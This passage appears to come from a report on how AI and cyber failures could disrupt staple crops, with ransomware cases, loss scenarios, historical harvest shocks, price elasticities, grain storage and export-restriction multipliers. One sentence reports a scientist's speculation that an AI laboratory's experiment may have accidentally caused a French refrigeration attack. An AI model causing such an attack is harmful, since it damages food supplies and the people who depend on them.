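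The filing is the better source, though AGCO also said it did not yet know the full scope of the incident. The point about existing products deserves the closest attention as the investigation continues, because software updates can reach many of them.

The timing limited the harm, because by mid-November most of the American maize harvest was in and the next planting season was months away. A backlog lasting into April would cause more trouble, but most farmers would still plant with the equipment they had.

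### More attacks, and faster ones

These cases are a small share of all attacks, and few people outside the affected firms hear about the rest. The Food and Ag-ISAC, through which American food and farm companies share information about cyber threats, counted 227 ransomware incidents in the sector from January to July 2026, up 62 percent from 140 in the same months of 2025 (*State of the Threat*, 2026).

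Food and farming accounted for about 5 percent of the ransomware attacks the group tracked, making it the eighth most targeted sector. The group reports a 22.7 percent rise across all sectors, but its totals for the two years show a slight fall, from 4,381 to 4,272. Attacks on food and farming grew faster than average in either case. The count includes victims of every size, though, and doesn't measure how much food any of them failed to deliver.

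Most of these attacks were opportunistic. Criminals look for any organisation with a weakness they can use, and some of those are food companies. This is mildly reassuring, because a criminal who did not set out to attack a grain company is unlikely to have picked the worst week of the harvest. However, the FBI's warning about planting and harvest shows that some criminals do time their attacks.

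AI helps people find and use software flaws faster. In August the Food and Ag-ISAC expected companies and researchers to disclose about 66,000 flaws in 2026, up from roughly 48,000 in 2025, and attributed the increase to AI-assisted discovery. By mid-November the total had already passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

The share of these flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 percent. If that share holds while the total number of flaws doubles, attackers will use twice as many. They also need less time, because writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw used to take days and AI tools can now do it in hours.

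Food companies are badly placed to keep up because a crop-processing plant cannot stop its line mid-harvest to install an update, and the makers of older industrial controllers may not offer one. AI also helps defenders by sorting through alerts and spotting equipment that behaves strangely, but many farms and small grain elevators have no one to act on the warnings.

It is harder to show that AI played a part in any particular incident. Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it had seen a huge rise in flaws found and exploited with AI, but did not know whether AI was used against the freezers. One computer scientist quoted by AsiaOne speculated that an AI laboratory's experiment might have accidentally caused the French attack. Britain's cybersecurity agency strongly expects AI-powered malware to be used in ransomware attacks on the country's essential services by 2028, according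 to Coker.

### Why fields have mostly escaped

Of the six incidents, only the solar storm and the attack on NEW Cooperative directly disrupted work with staple crops. AGCO's customers include many grain farmers, but the known damage was to factories and orders. None of the six is known to have reduced a harvest.

Attackers have hit food processors more than farms partly because processors are more likely to pay. A slaughterhouse or dairy loses income every hour it stands still, and its owner can afford a large ransom. A single grain farm has less money, and for much of the year it can manage without its computers for a week. Processing is also more concentrated than farming. Criminals stopped a quarter of American beef production by disrupting one company, while a quarter of American maize grows on many thousands of farms.

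Biology helps too. Maize keeps growing while the farm office is offline, whereas chilled food starts to spoil within hours of a refrigerator failing.

The record may also undercount incidents on farms. AGCO and Coca-Cola are publicly traded and must report serious incidents to regulators, but a family farm that loses its planting maps has no such duty and may tell only its equipment dealer. Unreported losses could add up for those farmers, but a big regional crop failure would probably not go unnoticed, because it would show up in yield surveys and satellite images.

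Asaf Tzachor, whose 2022 paper warned about shared farming platforms, told D'Agostino that food manufacturers, processors and packagers had suffered some 50 attacks in two years, none of them catastrophic. He suggested that this might be because farmers had not yet handed much control to machines. If he is right, this protection will weaken as driverless equipment spreads.

### Could a single incident cause a shortage?

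Morrison (2026), in *After the freezer hacks*, reports the view that one incident is unlikely to cause widespread food shortages, but that an attack at a critical time or on shared technology could seriously disrupt supply. Incidents so far fit the first part of that view. JBS recovered within days, Fairlife had stock to sell, and more than nine in ten French supermarkets escaped the October attack. No stoppage has yet outlasted both stocks and workarounds, which it would have to do to cause a shortage.

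The second half is harder to test because the dangerous conditions have so far occurred separately. NEW Cooperative lost its computers at harvest, but it was one business among many. The refrigeration attacks exploited shared equipment, but that equipment doesn't grow or store staple crops. The PTx stoppage was long enough to take up much of a planting season, but it began in November and seems to have spared the machines in the field. If a supplier like PTx lost a service that tractors need in order to run, and the outage lasted three weeks from late April, it would be a severe form of Scenario A or C, and the outcome could be very different from anything on this list.

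Past attackers' motives also make the record look more reassuring than it should. Ransomware gangs want payment, so they usually offer a way to restore what they have locked. Attackers who want to destroy or disrupt would have no reason to help anyone recover. Whoever attacked the freezers made no demand and ruined food. The Food and Ag-ISAC warns that politically motivated hackers are turning towards destructive attacks, and that governments are quietly gaining access to essential systems that they could disrupt in a future conflict.

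The view that one incident will not empty the shelves therefore holds for the accidents and extortion seen so far. It is less reliable for deliberate sabotage of a shared supplier, because farming has not yet experienced such an attack and the past five years of incidents provide little evidence about one.

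## How much grain could be lost, and what would that do to prices?

No AI fault has destroyed a large amount of grain, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the likely loss. Multiplying three numbers, two of them guesses, gives a rough figure. Past harvest failures help show whether the results are reasonable, and economists have measured how far prices moved when grain was short.

### Working out the loss

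The share of a world crop that a fault destroys is roughly:

share of world output in the affected region × share of that region's crop area using the failed system × share of yield lost on that area

The yield loss is an average over all farms that use the system, including those that found a workaround and lost nothing. The table applies the formula to Scenario A, in which a shared platform stops working, and Scenario B, in which a shared model gives wrong advice. The regional shares come from USDA's forecasts for 2026/27, and all other inputs are assumptions.

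| Case | Region's share of world crop | Area using the failed system | Average yield lost there | World crop lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A, mild | US, 31% of maize | 20% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 0.12% |
| Scenario A, severe | US, 31% of maize | 60% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 3.7% |
| Scenario B, mild | India, 28% of rice | 10% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 0.14% |
| Scenario B, severe | India, 28% of rice | 25% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 1.4% |

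In the mild version of Scenario A, one supplier's service goes down for a few days during American maize planting, and most of its customers steer by hand or wait. Even an estimate of a 2 percent loss may be too high, since US maize yields set a record in 2024 despite that year's solar storm.

In the severe version, an outage of about three weeks from late April stops machines entirely, not just their steering. It affects 60 percent of US maize area, which is close to the share that farmers managed with auto-steer in 2016, so this version assumes that all machines with auto-steer depend on one part. Some farmers borrow equipment and plant on time, while others plant late or leave fields empty. The United States loses 12 percent of its maize, or about 48 million tonnes, which equals three-fifths of its annual maize exports.

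In the mild version of Scenario B, a poor monsoon forecast misleads farmers on a tenth of India's rice area. In the severe version, the forecast leads farmers to sow far too early. About half of India's farmland has no irrigation, and about half of the farmers in one of the surveys described earlier said they had changed their plans because of a forecast, so a quarter of the rice area might follow the bad advice. This assumes that the forecast reaches every rice grower without irrigation, which India's programme has not yet achieved. With a quarter of the area sown too early, India loses 5 percent of its rice.

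These results depend heavily on the guesses. Halving both assumed inputs in the severe version of Scenario A cuts the loss from 3.7 percent of world maize to 0.9 percent. The formula also treats every hectare as equally productive, so it understates the loss if the most automated farms have the highest yields.

### How these losses compare with real ones

American maize has already had one failure caused by a shared component, a trait bred into the seed. From the early 1960s, seed companies used this trait, called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, because it saved them the cost of removing tassels by hand. By 1970, 85 to 90 percent of US maize carried it. When the companies adopted the trait, they did not know that it also made maize highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

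There was some warning before the 1970 epidemic. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) traces the strain to the Philippines in 1961 and to the main US maize region in 1969. It reports that the blight destroyed 15 percent of the US crop in 1970, at a cost of $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 percent. These estimates imply an average yield loss of 17 to 19 percent in the fields that carried the trait, close to the 20 percent assumed in the severe scenarios. Losing the same share of the US crop today would remove almost 5 percent of the world's maize.

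The blight shows that a hidden weakness in one shared part can reach most of a major crop. It also shows that the damage can be uneven, as yields fell far below normal in the south-east but were normal or better in much of the north and west. It is a poorer guide to how long a software fault would last, because farmers could not replace seed already in the ground, whereas engineers may be able to repair software within days. The fungus also spread from field to field, so the epidemic more closely matches Scenario D, in which AI helps someone spread a crop disease, though even this epidemic lasted only one season.

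Harvest records show what crop losses the world has coped with. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) converts each country's output of the main crops into calories for every year from 1961 to 2023. It estimates a smooth trend from the years on either side and counts a shock when output was below the trend and lower than the year before.

The worst crop loss in each country averaged 29 percent, although in Asia and Central Europe it was typically between 5 and 15 percent. World losses were much smaller, because bad harvests in some places coincided with good ones elsewhere. World output fell more than 3 percent short about 10 percent of the time, and more than 5 percent short only once, in 1988. That year, drought cut US output by 29 percent, and the world lost just over 5.5 percent of its crop calories.

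Even the severe version of Scenario A is modest on this scale, and the world has been through many years with losses that large. It removes 3.7 percent of the world's maize, but only 1.8 percent of its wheat, maize and rice combined, and a smaller share of the wider range of crops that Jehn and colleagues counted.

However, the comparison is limited because pooling all crops hides heavy losses in one of them. A good potato harvest elsewhere would do little to help a country that depends on imported maize. The worst US shock in the study was the 1983 drought, and pests and diseases rarely appear among the worst shocks anywhere, partly because they tend to attack a single crop.

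The record also provides no measure of how often AI systems will fail. Bad weather caused most of the worst national shocks, and the study has no category for technology failures. A software fault may not follow the weather patterns that let good harvests offset bad ones. Farms in both the United States and Brazil could lose the same service in the same month. The resulting loss would also add to any weather losses that year. If drought had already cut world output by 3 percent, a fault that would otherwise cause an ordinary bad year could produce one of the worst on record.

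Much larger losses are possible if farms lose more than their digital systems. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated crop yields after a worldwide collapse of electricity grids. They thought a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme pandemic or coordinated cyberattacks could cause such a collapse. They used maps of yields, climate and farm inputs to estimate how much each input affects yields, then reduced the inputs in their model.

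In the first year, wheat yields fell by 37 percent, rice by 32 percent, maize by 30 percent and soybeans by 15 percent. Once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, the losses grew to 48 percent for wheat and maize, 42 percent for soybeans and 35 percent for rice.

These figures cannot be used for the yield loss in Scenario A. The first-year estimate assumes that tractors still have fuel and work normally, while electric irrigation pumps stop and supplies of fertiliser and pesticides fall by about 90 percent. If a farming platform failed, farmers would still have fertiliser but might not be able to use their machines.

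The study's estimate for machinery alone comes closer. With other inputs unchanged, soybean yields were 36 percent lower without machines. But this comes from comparing mechanised land with places where people already farm with animals and hand tools. A large Iowa farm with two workers and no draft animals could do much worse if its machines stayed off all season, or lose almost nothing if they were working again within a week. The model also showed rice yields rising by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which suggests that some of its estimated effects of inputs reflect other differences between places.

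The infrastructure estimates are more useful as an outer limit, because they show what might happen if an attack disabled power grids for a year or more, rather than a farm supplier for a few weeks. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI among the possible causes of an extreme food shock. It estimates that disruptions to trade and to supplies of fertiliser, fuel and machinery could cut staple output by up to 40 percent. It defines a catastrophic failure as one that reduces the world's food supply by at least 5 to 10 percent, and none of the four cases in the table comes near that.

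Jehn is an author of all three studies and works with several of the other authors at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that plans for food catastrophes. It focuses mainly on extreme cases, but the figures for historical losses come from public FAO data that others can check.

### From lost grain to higher prices

A shortage ends when consumption falls, supply rises, or both. Suppose a harvest falls short by 3 percent. If each 1 percent rise in price makes buyers use 0.05 percent less and producers supply 0.10 percent more, it closes 0.15 percentage points of the gap. Closing the whole gap takes a rise of 3 divided by 0.15, or 20 percent. As a general rule:

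price rise (%) ≈ loss (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + size of the demand elasticity)

The elasticities are hard to measure because prices and quantities affect each other. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Roberts and Schlenker (2013) estimated supply and demand separately by using unexpected changes in yields, which come mostly from the weather. A poor harvest this year raises prices without changing how much people would buy at a given price, so the fall in consumption shows how demand responds to price. A poor harvest last year drained stocks that traders now want to refill, which raises the price farmers expect for their next crop. The change in output then shows how supply responds.

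Maize, wheat, rice and soybeans supply about 75 percent of the calories people consume, and their prices tend to move together. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, a preliminary paper by Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), compares estimates that combine the four crops into a single measure of calories with a revised set. The revision allowed for influences that last several years, such as a persistent pest or a new farming technique, but the results changed little.

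| Estimate | Crops | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise from a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Schlenker | Four staples combined | 0.09 to 0.11 | −0.03 to −0.07 | 5.8% to 7.9% |
| Berry and colleagues, revised | Four staples combined | 0.10 to 0.13 | −0.02 to −0.06 | 5.5% to 7.2% |
| Valenti and colleagues | Wheat only | 0.03 | −0.41 | 2.3% |

The ranges in the table come from different versions of the same model and leave out much of the statistical uncertainty. In one version of the revised estimates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the price rise from a 1 percent loss runs from 3.5 to 12 percent. A 3 percent loss could therefore raise prices by about 10 to 36 percent.

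The wheat figures in the last row come from *Understanding the role of supply and demand factors* (Valenti, Bertoni and colleagues, 2025), which covers the world wheat market from 1960 to 2022. It found that wheat farmers barely respond to price within the year, but that buyers respond much more than the estimates for all four staples suggest. Supply shocks explained only about 20 percent of the changes in wheat prices, while shifts in consumer demand explained nearly 70 percent.

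The predicted price rise depends heavily on the choice of estimate. A loss of 3 percent of the world's wheat is about 25 million tonnes, or more than a quarter of Russia's crop. With combined elasticities of 0.15, near the middle of the estimates for the four staples, the price rises by about 20 percent before anyone releases stocks. Wheat that cost $250 a tonne would cost $300. With the wheat-only estimates, the same loss raises the price by about 7 percent.

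Much of the difference probably comes from buyers switching between grains. When only wheat is short, livestock farmers can feed their animals maize and some households can buy rice, but buyers have few alternatives when all the staples are short together. Measuring the loss against all the grain allows the estimates for the four staples to account for this. Losing 25 million tonnes of wheat removes about 0.9 percent of the world's wheat, maize and rice, and dividing that by 0.15 gives a price rise of about 6 percent. This is very close to the wheat-only result, although the two methods are quite different.

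For wheat alone, 20 percent is therefore towards the high end for a year's average price, unless buyers find it hard to switch. They might, at least for a while, because bakeries cannot easily replace wheat flour and animals eat only a fifth of the world's wheat. Valenti and colleagues also used yearly average prices, which smooth out spikes lasting weeks or months.

The 0.15 figure implies that prices would rise by less than 1 percent in the mild versions of both AI scenarios, which would be hard to tell from ordinary market movements. It implies that rice prices would rise by about 9 percent in the severe version of Scenario B. In the severe version of Scenario A, maize prices would rise by about 25 percent if buyers cannot switch to other grains, or about 12 percent if the shortage spreads evenly across the three grains. These figures assume that governments do not intervene in trade;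 export restrictions would raise prices further.

### What stocks change

The price rule assumes that consumers and farmers must close the whole gap left by missing grain immediately, but in practice merchants sell grain from storage. Economists describe the merchants' behaviour with the competitive storage model, which Angus Deaton, Guy Laroque and Brian Wright did much to develop.

In this model, a merchant stores grain when next year's expected price will cover today's price, the cost of storage and the interest on the money tied up. Merchants keep buying until the opportunity for profit disappears. If P is today's price, k the cost of storing a tonne for a year, E the price merchants expect next year and r the interest rate, then while they hold stocks:

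P + k = E ÷ (1 + r)

When a harvest fails, the current price of grain rises and storing it becomes less attractive. Merchants therefore sell some of their stocks, which limits the rise. They do not sell everything at once, because smaller stocks also make next year's grain more valuable. This spreads the shortage and the price rise over more than one year.

This works only while there is grain left to sell, because merchants can store grain from a good year but can't use next year's harvest to meet this year's demand. Once stocks run out, today's price can rise well above the level in the equation, and consumers must cut their use by a tonne for each further tonne lost. The same shortfall may therefore hardly move prices in one year and cause a spike in another.

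Roberts and Tran (2012) used a storage model to study US rules requiring fuel companies to use ethanol, most of which comes from maize. They found that the rules could account for 11 to 30 percent of the rise in food prices from 2005 to 2011, depending on the elasticities. The effect also depended on how much grain was in storage when the market learned of the new demand. News of a large AI failure would similarly affect prices more if stores were low.

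The harvest data fit this account. Berry and colleagues report that an unexpected 1 percent fall in yields raised prices by 4.3 to 5.5 percent that year. At the demand elasticities they give, that price rise would cut consumption by less than 0.3 percent, so stored grain must have covered most of the shortfall. The same fall in yields also raised futures prices for the next year's harvest by 3.2 to 4.0 percent, as the model predicts when stocks need rebuilding. An AI fault that reduced yields could therefore keep grain prices high for more than a year, even if engineers repaired it in a month.

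Reworking the 3 percent wheat loss shows how much stocks matter. The last column uses the wheat-only elasticities.

| Situation | Loss left to absorb | Price rise, four-staple elasticities | Price rise, wheat-only elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample stocks cover two-thirds of the loss (assumed) | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Nobody releases stocks, but farmers can supply more | 3% | 20% | 7% |
| Stocks have run out and the next harvest is months away | 3% | 60% | 7% |

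With ample stocks, merchants sell about 16 million tonnes and buyers do without the remaining 8 million or so. With stocks gone and no new harvest due, farmers cannot respond, so the calculation uses only the demand elasticity of 0.05 and the price rise triples to 60 percent. Simple division is less accurate for changes this large. If the elasticity stays constant as the price climbs, the rise is closer to 84 percent.

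The wheat-only column barely changes between the last two rows because, in those estimates, nearly all the adjustment comes from buyers rather than farmers. If Valenti and colleagues are right about demand, running out of wheat stocks is much less dangerous than the four-staple figures suggest. But their estimate describes ordinary years with some grain in storage, so it may not hold when stocks are almost gone and buyers have already given up the uses they can easily do without.

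The model also assumes that owners sell when it is profitable, but governments may keep their reserves however high the price goes. Merchants cannot sell all their grain either, because mills, ports and ships need some on hand to operate. The main exporters' wheat stocks are currently more than twice the loss in this example, while maize stocks outside China are much thinner. The severe version of Scenario A, which affects maize, is therefore more worrying than a wheat failure of similar size.

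Maize has another buffer in the ethanol industry. In August 2012, Berry and colleagues predicted that heat and drought would cut the US maize crop by 14 percent, slightly more than the loss in the severe version of Scenario A. The predicted loss was a little less than half of the maize needed to meet the ethanol requirement. Suspending the requirement could therefore free a large amount of grain for food and feed, though not all the maize used to meet it, because fuel companies also use ethanol to raise the octane of petrol. If the government kept the requirement in full, fuel producers would take their usual amount and everyone else would have to absorb the whole loss.

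A loss can also raise prices more if it follows a poor harvest. Suppose drought cuts the wheat crop by 3 percent one year and a software fault cuts it by another 3 percent the next. Merchants might cover most of the drought loss from storage, so the price would rise only moderately. The fault would then strike before they had rebuilt their stocks, and the price could rise several times as much.

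## How do export restrictions enlarge a price spike?

The price rises calculated so far assume that governments don't intervene in trade, but they usually do when grain is scarce. Exporting countries restrict exports, importing countries make imports cheaper, and both responses raise the world price further. The main evidence comes from the food crises of 1972-74, 2007-08 and 2010-11, none of which involved AI.

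### Why exporters and importers both step in

When the world price of wheat climbs from $250 to $300 a tonne, merchants in an exporting country can earn more by selling abroad, and millers at home must match the foreign price or go without. If the government imposes a $50 export tax, a merchant who sells abroad for $300 keeps only $250, and so will accept $250 from a local mill. The tax protects shoppers quickly and raises revenue, but farmers miss out on the higher price and foreign buyers are offered less grain. A ban has similar effects but raises no revenue.

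An importing government can protect its shoppers by cutting its tariff or, if that is not enough, by subsidising imports. Exporters and importers both intervened when the world price of rice rose by 113 percent between 2006 and 2008. *Grain Price Spikes and Beggar-thy-neighbor Policy Responses* (Jensen and Anderson, 2014) calculates how this affected the prices farmers received. Thailand, an exporter, held its price 20 percent below the world price in 2006 and 40 percent below it in 2008, so Thai prices rose by only 61 percent. Malaysia, an importer, moved its price from about 45 percent above the world price to 14 percent below it, and Malaysian prices rose by 27 percent.

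Export taxes and import tariff cuts work well only while few other countries copy them. Export taxes reduce the grain on offer abroad, which raises the world price. Importing countries then cut their tariffs, which keeps up their demand and raises the world price again. As a result, the exporting countries' original taxes no longer hold prices down at home.

Export restrictions don't replace the lost grain, so somebody still has to consume less. If exporters and importers all try equally hard to hold down their domestic prices, those prices end up where they would have been if nobody had intervened. The world price is higher, though, so importing countries pay exporting countries more for the same amount of grain. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) compares this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better once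 everyone is standing but anyone who stays seated sees worse.

### How insulation multiplies a shock

Martin and Anderson's formula gives the change in the world price after a shock to the harvest:

p* = Σ Hᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ (Gᵢηᵢθᵢ − Hᵢγᵢφᵢ)

The sign Σ means adding up over all countries, and the small i marks a figure for one country.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p* | Percentage change in the world price |
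| Hᵢ | The country's share of world production |
| vᵢ | Percentage change in its output due to the shock (negative for a loss) |
| Gᵢ | The country's share of world consumption |
| ηᵢ | Its price elasticity of demand (negative) |
| γᵢ | Its price elasticity of supply |
| θᵢ | Price transmission to its consumers |
| φᵢ | Price transmission to its farmers |

The first sum is the world's loss of grain, and the second is how much buyers and farmers adjust for each 1 percent rise in the world price. With full transmission, θ and φ both equal 1 and the formula becomes the price rule used earlier. With less transmission, the second sum is smaller because people respond only to the part of the price rise that reaches them.

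With a demand elasticity of −0.05 and a supply elasticity of 0.10, the same 3 percent wheat loss raises the world price by −3 ÷ (−0.05 − 0.10), or 20 percent, if the whole price change reaches domestic markets. If only half of it does, both elasticities are in effect halved, which doubles the effect of any shock on the world price. The wheat loss then raises the price by −3 ÷ (−0.025 − 0.05), or 40 percent.

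Half is a realistic estimate of how much of a change in the world price reaches domestic markets within a year. *Export restrictions and food market instability* (Anderson, Martin and Nelgen, 2010) estimates this share for 75 countries from 1985 to 2007. It was about half for rice and wheat, and a little under 60 percent for maize.

Individual countries can differ widely from the average of one half. This table shows how the 3 percent wheat loss would affect countries with different policies if the world price rose by 40 percent.

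| Share of the world price rise that the country lets in | Domestic price rise |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A quarter | 10% |
| Half | 20% |
| All | 40% |

If no country insulated its market, prices would rise 20 percent everywhere. A country that lets in half the increase therefore gains nothing from its policy, and one that stays open sees its price rise twice as much as it otherwise would. But a country that insulates more than average does gain, which helps explain why governments keep trying. Martin and Anderson found that Asian countries restrained their wheat prices much more than African or Latin American countries did in 2006-08. Asian policies may therefore have moved some of the instability to other regions.

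The 40 percent figure could be too high. The calculation uses elasticities from Roberts and Schlenker, who compared consumption with world prices over decades when many governments were already insulating their markets. Martin and Minot (2022), in *The impacts of price insulation on world wheat markets*, note that those estimates don't adjust for that insulation. Consumption may have responded weakly partly because some shoppers never faced the higher price. If so, the original 20 percent figure already includes a normal amount of insulation, and the price would rise by 40 percent only if governments reacted much more strongly than usual.

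The formula can be applied to the AI scenarios with the same caution. In the severe version of Scenario A, where American farms lose a shared platform, export restrictions would enlarge the rise in maize prices from 12–25 percent to about 20–40 percent.

Scenario B is more troubling at this stage because the country that loses the crop is also the largest rice exporter. In its severe version, India loses about 7.5 million tonnes of rice because of a wrong monsoon forecast. If the government responded by banning exports, foreign buyers would lose access to 25 million tonnes, more than three times the crop loss.

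### Insulation in 1972-74 and 2005-08

Martin and Anderson measured the effect of insulation in past crises by comparing domestic prices with world prices in each country, then averaging the results, weighted by consumption. Domestic rice prices were on average 33 percent above the world price in 2005 and 28 percent below it by 2008, so the ratio of domestic to world prices fell by 46 percent.

The estimate assumes that farmers had no time to grow more and that buyers in every country were equally sensitive to price. The elasticities then cancel out, and a 46 percent fall in the ratio adds roughly 46 percent to the world price. The actual increase was 127 percent, which is what results from compounding the 46 percent rise from insulation with a rise of about 55 percent from everything else. Insulation's share is about 45 percent of the sum of those two rises. For wheat, which rose by 114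 percent, insulation's share was about 30 percent.

By the same comparison, governments insulated rice markets even more strongly in the 1970s. The table uses Martin and Anderson's data to show how far the ratio of domestic to world prices fell.

| Countries | Rice, 1972-74 | Rice, 2005-08 | Wheat, 1972-74 | Wheat, 2005-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 58% | 46% | 30% | 28% |
| High-income | 59% | 37% | 28% | 14% |
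| Developing | 56% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The earlier crisis began differently. Headey and Fan's *Reflections on the Global Food Crisis* attributes it mainly to a surge in American wheat exports to the Soviet bloc. But once prices were climbing, governments responded much as they did a generation later.

High-income countries have since become more willing to let their domestic prices move with world prices. This helps the wheat market more than the rice market, because countries that do not class themselves as developing eat 27 percent of the world's wheat but only 3 percent of its rice. The rice market depends almost entirely on what governments in Asia decide.

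### Do the estimates hold up?

Martin and Anderson's assumptions are crude because, in reality, farmers can respond a little within three years, livestock owners switch between grains, and some buyers are more sensitive to price than others. Jensen and Anderson therefore repeated the exercise with GTAP, a widely used model of the world economy that links crops, livestock and other industries across countries. They put the actual changes in trade policy into the model and separated the effect of those changes from that of the original shortages.

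| Crop | World price rise, 2006-08 | Share due to trade policy, simple method | Share due to trade policy, economy-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 113% | About two-fifths | Just under one-third |
| Maize and other coarse grains | 83% | About one-tenth | About one-ninth |
| Wheat | 70% | About one-fifth | About one-fifteenth |

The simple estimates in this table come from a later study of slightly different years, so they differ a little from Martin and Anderson's. Jensen and Anderson describe their own results as only a little smaller, which is fair for rice and maize but not for wheat. The simple method weights each country by how much grain it consumes, while the economy-wide model is based on how much each policy changed the country's net trade. A country that eats a lot of wheat but trades little of it therefore matters much more in the simple method.

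In the economy-wide model, farmers and buyers respond more than they probably can in a few months, so it is likely to understate the effect of trade policy in a sudden shock. The simple method is likely to overstate it. The finding for rice is fairly solid, since trade policy accounts for a large share of the price rise under both methods. For wheat, the share could be anywhere from 7 to 30 percent. Martin and Minot found that insulation turned a 40 percent rise in wheat prices into a 96 percent rise between early 2020 and spring 2022, but they used a version of the simple method, so their result does not narrow that range.

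Jensen and Anderson also estimated that domestic rice prices rose, on average, by only a quarter less than they would have without the changes in policy. For wheat and coarse grains, the rise was one-eleventh smaller.

The simple formula also wrongly treats transmission as fixed. *Trade policies and the transmission of international to domestic prices*, by Hoffmann, Kastens and colleagues, found that transmission weakens when prices are high. In a typical wheat market, a $1 rise in the world price added about 90 cents to the domestic price in normal times, but only about 50 cents once the world price had passed a threshold, usually between $250 and $300 a tonne. The published version, *Food Price Crises and the Insulation of Domestic Grain Markets* (2026), confirms the pattern for 2007-08 and 2022. A shock may therefore have a larger effect when grain is already expensive.

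Hoffmann and colleagues then checked whether trade policy explained the change. Wheat exporters switched to stronger insulation 55 times, but only 13 of those switches came within three months after a new export restriction. Among wheat importers, one of 39 switches followed a tariff cut or similar measure. The database they used probably misses some measures, such as a state trading agency selling imported grain at a loss. But governments also insulate their markets by controlling shop prices and releasing stored grain. A government that sells from its own reserves can hold down prices without taking grain from anyone else, so some of the apparent insulation may not harm other countries.

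### What else caused the 2007-08 crisis?

Insulation enlarges a price rise that something else has started. Economists have proposed many initial causes for the 2007-08 rise. Headey and Fan reviewed them and concluded that several acted together, and that different causes mattered for different crops.

High oil prices made grain more expensive to grow and gave oil-exporting countries more money to spend on it. They also increased demand for biofuels, which mattered most for maize. Headey and Fan calculate that the extra American maize used for fuel was about as large a quantity as the wheat the Soviet bloc bought in the 1970s. A weak dollar also contributed by making grain priced in dollars cheaper for buyers with other currencies, and low interest rates encouraged investors to move money into commodities. Drought in Australia and bad weather in Ukraine hurt wheat crops, and export restrictions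 followed.

Rice was the exception. Its price rose mostly in the first few months of 2008, and Headey and Fan attribute nearly all of that rise to export restrictions and precautionary buying by importers. This agrees with the model results, in which trade policy matters far more for rice than for other grains.

Headey and Fan give much less weight to some popular explanations. Rising demand from China and India was an unlikely cause because both countries largely fed themselves, though India did affect the market by banning rice exports in November 2007. Headey and Fan are agnostic about speculation. Futures prices reflect what traders expect, so a rise in futures before a rise in grain prices does not prove that traders caused the later rise.

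They also regard low stocks as a result of strong demand and trade shocks, not an independent cause. They may be right about why stocks fell, but low stocks still left merchants with less grain to sell when the next shock came.

Biofuels and trade policy can each account for a large part of the same price increase, so the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 percent. For example, if insulation doubles the effect of a shock, removing the insulation halves the price rise, while removing the shock prevents it entirely.

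### How one restriction leads to another

In Martin and Anderson's formula, each country passes on a set share of the world price. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2016), in *Food prices and the multiplier effect of trade policy*, instead model governments that keep adjusting their trade policy as the world price moves. Their model is based on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. While food costs roughly what people are used to, the government does nothing. Once the price passes that level, it taxes exports or subsidises imports to bring the domestic price back down.

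Suppose people in the exporting countries are used to paying $280 a tonne for wheat and a shock lifts the world price to $300. The exporters impose a tax of $20. If half of any such tax feeds into the world price, that price rises to $310, so the exporters need another $10 of tax. That adds $5 to the world price, and so on in ever smaller steps, until the tax is $40 and the world price is $320. If s is the share of the tax that feeds into the world price:

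final tax = first gap between the world price and the accustomed price ÷ (1 − s)

The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − s), which here equals 2, and it grows as more countries take part. If every exporter and importer tried to hold its price fixed, s would reach 1 and the multiplier would be infinite, because no country would cut its consumption. Giordani and colleagues note that the effect is weaker when countries have different ideas of a normal price, since fewer of them act at once.

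To test the model, Giordani and colleagues collected 281 export restrictions and import-barrier cuts from 2008 to 2011, covering 77 countries and 33 foods. When the share of world trade in a food covered by such measures rose by one percentage point, the chance that another country had one in place rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 points in most versions of the test, though one method gave only 0.05. Each extra point of coverage also raised staple food prices by 1.1 to 2.8 percent. In a summary of earlier results for the economics website VoxEU, the same team estimated that food prices in 2008-10 would have been 13 percent lower on average if exporters had imposed no new restrictions.

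Governments may also act at the same time simply because they see the same bad news. The researchers tried to allow for this by using influences on trade policy that have little to do with harvests, such as elections in the largest trading countries. That makes the finding more credible, but the data omit subsidies and the severity of each measure.

Russia's 2010 wheat export ban shows how this can happen. After drought and wildfires that summer, the government announced that it would suspend exports, and the world price of wheat rose by more than half. By November, according to Anderson and colleagues, Ukraine, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had also restricted or banned exports, and India still had bans in place from the previous crisis. The order of events fits the multiplier but does not prove it, because drought also damaged crops in some of Russia's neighbours, which might have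 restricted exports anyway.

### Why trade rules barely constrain exporters

The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits its members' import restrictions much more strictly than their export restrictions. Its rules forbid most limits on the quantity a country may export, but they allow exceptions for food. Most countries have made no binding promise to cap their export taxes. Countries have promised maximum import tariffs, but these are usually far above what they actually charge, so they can cut tariffs when prices rise and restore them later without breaking any promise.

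Japan proposed in 2000 that countries replace export restrictions with taxes and agree on limits for those taxes. A year later, Jordan proposed banning restrictions and capping export taxes at zero. Argentina, which taxed its farm exports heavily, led the opposition. Jensen and Anderson point out that exporters that never restrict sales also have little reason to push for new rules, because they earn more when their competitors restrict theirs. Trade negotiators also tend to represent industries that want to export more, and price spikes are too infrequent to keep importers' concerns a priority.

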